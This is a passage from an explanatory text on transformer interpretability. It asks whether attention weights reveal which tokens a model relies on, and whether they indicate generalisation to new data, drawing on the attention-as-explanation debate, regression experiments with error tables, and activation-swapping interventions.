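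Two very different attention patterns can give the same answer. Suppose "dogs" and "by" both pass on a support of 0.8 for "bark". The total support is then 0.8 whether attention is 90% on "dogs" and 10% on "by" or the reverse. This can easily happen in a recurrent network, because the vector at "by" already contains information about the words before it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Weights found for one input at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, may not belong to any model that training could produce. They proposed four tests:

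- Freeze attention at a plain average and retrain. If accuracy stays the same, the task is unsuitable for judging attention, because it doesn't need it.
- Train the model from several random starts to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the learned weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If they help, they contain information about which words matter.
- Train a complete second model to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible.

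The fourth test produced reliable alternative models, but their weights were poor guides for the simpler model. The learned weights therefore contained information that the alternative models' weights lacked. The results also depended strongly on the task.

The two sets of findings are compatible because learned attention can pick out informative words even when another pattern would have produced the same predictions. But the guide test succeeding shows only that those words matter for the task. A model could attend to an informative word and still base its answer on something else.

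*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical objection. It sees little reason to prefer attention weights for ranking input words by their influence on a prediction, because other methods were designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends great caution but says attention can help diagnose faults when someone knows which parts of the input should matter and the model attends to others.

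Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B support the caution, since attention weights alone did not reliably show what tokens contributed to a layer's output. The direction of the value vectors supplied most of the missing information, and anyone who can inspect the model can measure that direction.

### Sharper attention, worse predictions

A change in the attention ratio is no more reliable as a sign of how a model will do on new data. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on regression problems. Each prompt gives several values of x with the value of a polynomial at each, then a new x, and the model has to predict the polynomial's value there. The data has no noise, so ordinary regression gives the exact answer once the prompt has enough examples.

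In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients were between −1 and 1. The researchers then widened the coefficients' range to between −σ and σ. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 at σ = 1, 0.04 at σ = 2, 0.62 at σ = 3 and 27 at σ = 10. The error grew partly because larger coefficients make the answers larger. But even when divided by the average squared size of the answers, it rose from 0.00002 to 0.65, where 1 is the error from always answering zero.

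In another experiment, the examples stayed in the training range and only the final x moved outside it. The gap between the two highest scores in the first layer grew sharply. Naim and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention was with the effective context size, 1/Σwⱼ², where wⱼ are the attention weights. It equals n when n tokens share the attention equally and 1 when a single token gets all of it. At σ = 9, it had fallen to about 1.8 on average, the same value as when one token gets two-thirds of the attention and another gets one-third.

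This result shows that attention can be sharp even when the model fails. Someone who saw only the attention map might conclude that the model had become more certain about which example to use, but fitting a line takes two examples of two tokens each. The low figure does not prove that the model lacks information, because different heads can attend to different examples.

If concentration caused the failure, spreading the attention out again should help, so Naim and colleagues raised the softmax temperature of the trained model. The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines. The first row comes from the paper's main evaluation, so small differences between the first two rows mean little.

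| Temperature | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 (almost uniform) | 0.27 | 2.9 | 41 |

Flattening attention didn't help, and strong flattening made the errors worse. Models trained from scratch with a higher temperature also failed under the shift, as did models that replaced softmax with one of several alternatives, including entmax.

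One experiment measured the concentration with the final x outside its usual range, while the other tested the flattening with larger coefficients. The results therefore don't rule out that concentration does harm when x shifts, but they do show that making an attention layer less selective is not a general fix.

Widening the range of the training data helped much more. A model trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at σ = 5, compared with 4.3 for the original model. At σ = 10, beyond its training range, its error was 1.6 instead of 27. However, it was less accurate on small coefficients, and a model trained on values between −100 and 100 did badly everywhere.

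In the theorem of Deng and colleagues, by contrast, attention on unfamiliar features usually becomes more uniform as predictions get worse. Attention can therefore become either sharper or more uniform when a model fails on new data, so neither change reliably indicates failure.

### From a high ratio to reliance on the token

Drawing a conclusion about new data from an attention map takes three inferences. The first is that if the model attends strongly to a token, it relies on that token. Strong attention can't establish this, because the token's contribution also depends on its value vector, and another head may cancel it.

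Researchers can intervene on a model to test directly whether its prediction depends on what an attention head takes from a particular word. Suppose a model that has read "The dogs by the gate" prefers "bark" to "barks". Researchers can run it on "The dog by the gate" and save one head's value vector for "dog". They then run the original sentence again with that vector in place of the one for "dogs", leaving everything else unchanged. If the preference for "bark" mostly disappears, the prediction depends on what that head takes from the word. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may supply the same information, so the test has to be repeated with several heads together.

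Substituting a vector from a similar sentence is safer than deleting something, because a deletion can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Deletion can therefore make a component look essential even when a model can be trained to work without it, as Naim and colleagues found with the final normalisation. Removing it from their trained model raised the error on familiar data from 0.000009 to 434, but a model trained without it from the start had an error of 0.0000044.

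We can infer somewhat more from a very low attention weight than from a high one. A token's contribution through a head can't be longer than its weight times the length of its value vector. If the weight is 0.001 and the vector has length 5, the contribution has a length of at most 0.005. In a deep model, however, this bound covers only what the head takes directly from the token's own position. An earlier layer may already have copied the grammatical number of "dogs" to "gate", and a later layer can read it there without attending to "dogs".

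### From reliance to the right relation

Suppose the intervention shows that the model relies on "dogs". It might do so because "dogs" is the subject or because it is the first noun in the sentence. Or the model may prefer plural verbs anyway, with "dogs" strengthening that preference a little. To tell these rules apart, researchers need sentences where the rules lead to different verb forms.

| Sentence to complete | Subject decides | First noun decides | Nearest noun decides | Always plural |
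|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs by the gate … | bark | bark | barks | bark |
| Near the gate the dogs … | bark | barks | bark | bark |
| The dog by the gates … | barks | barks | bark | bark |

Each of these four rules gives a different set of answers, so three sentences are enough to tell them apart. A real test needs many sentences with different words, because a model may have memorised some of the combinations. It can also include only rules that someone has thought of, so a model that follows some other rule may look as if it follows one of those tested.

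Attention maps can help show whether a feature will generalise, provided the sentences vary. If a head's weight stays on the second word when the subject moves, the head follows position. Random text is another quick way to check for this, as the diagonal heads show. If a head always weights "dogs" heavily when the query is "gate", whatever the sentence means, it may still reflect word associations from early training.

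The intervention from the first inference should accompany these tests. A model could use another head to choose the right verb in all three sentences, while the head under study follows a shortcut that happens not to affect the answer.

### From the right relation to success on new data

A model can rely on the right token and still fail on new data, because attention is only one part of the computation. Naim and colleagues prove this for any transformer that normalises its final vector and then applies a continuous function to produce a number. Normalisation limits the vector's size, so the function can only produce predictions within fixed limits. If the correct answer lies far enough outside those limits, the model gets it wrong even with perfect attention.

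The model retrained without final normalisation had no such limit, but its error at σ = 10 was 36, slightly higher than the original model's, so the limit was not the only problem in these experiments. When the researchers multiplied all the example values in a prompt by the same factor, both models' predictions grew by less than that factor. A correct regression rule's predictions would have grown by exactly that factor.

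Showing that a feature will generalise requires testing the model on new data that differs in the way that matters. A model that finds the subject in short sentences may lose it in long ones because its attention disperses over more tokens. A model that handles new layouts may still fail on unfamiliar words. Changing one property at a time shows which change causes a failure, but combinations also need testing, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together.

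The training data can help indicate whether a feature will generalise. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the max-sum ratio of the training distances predicts whether the learned rule will still work on a new layout. For the regression models, the range of the training values predicted the errors better than the sharpness of attention did. Ordinary text has no single number like this, but researchers with access to the training text can check whether a relation occurs in varied positions and with varied words.

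Repeating the intervention on the new data tests whether the model still relies on the same feature, which accuracy alone can't show. Suppose the model gets the verb right in both familiar and new sentences, but swapping the vector from "dogs" changes the verb only in the familiar ones. Then the model is getting the new sentences right in some other way, and its accuracy on them is no evidence that the original feature generalises.
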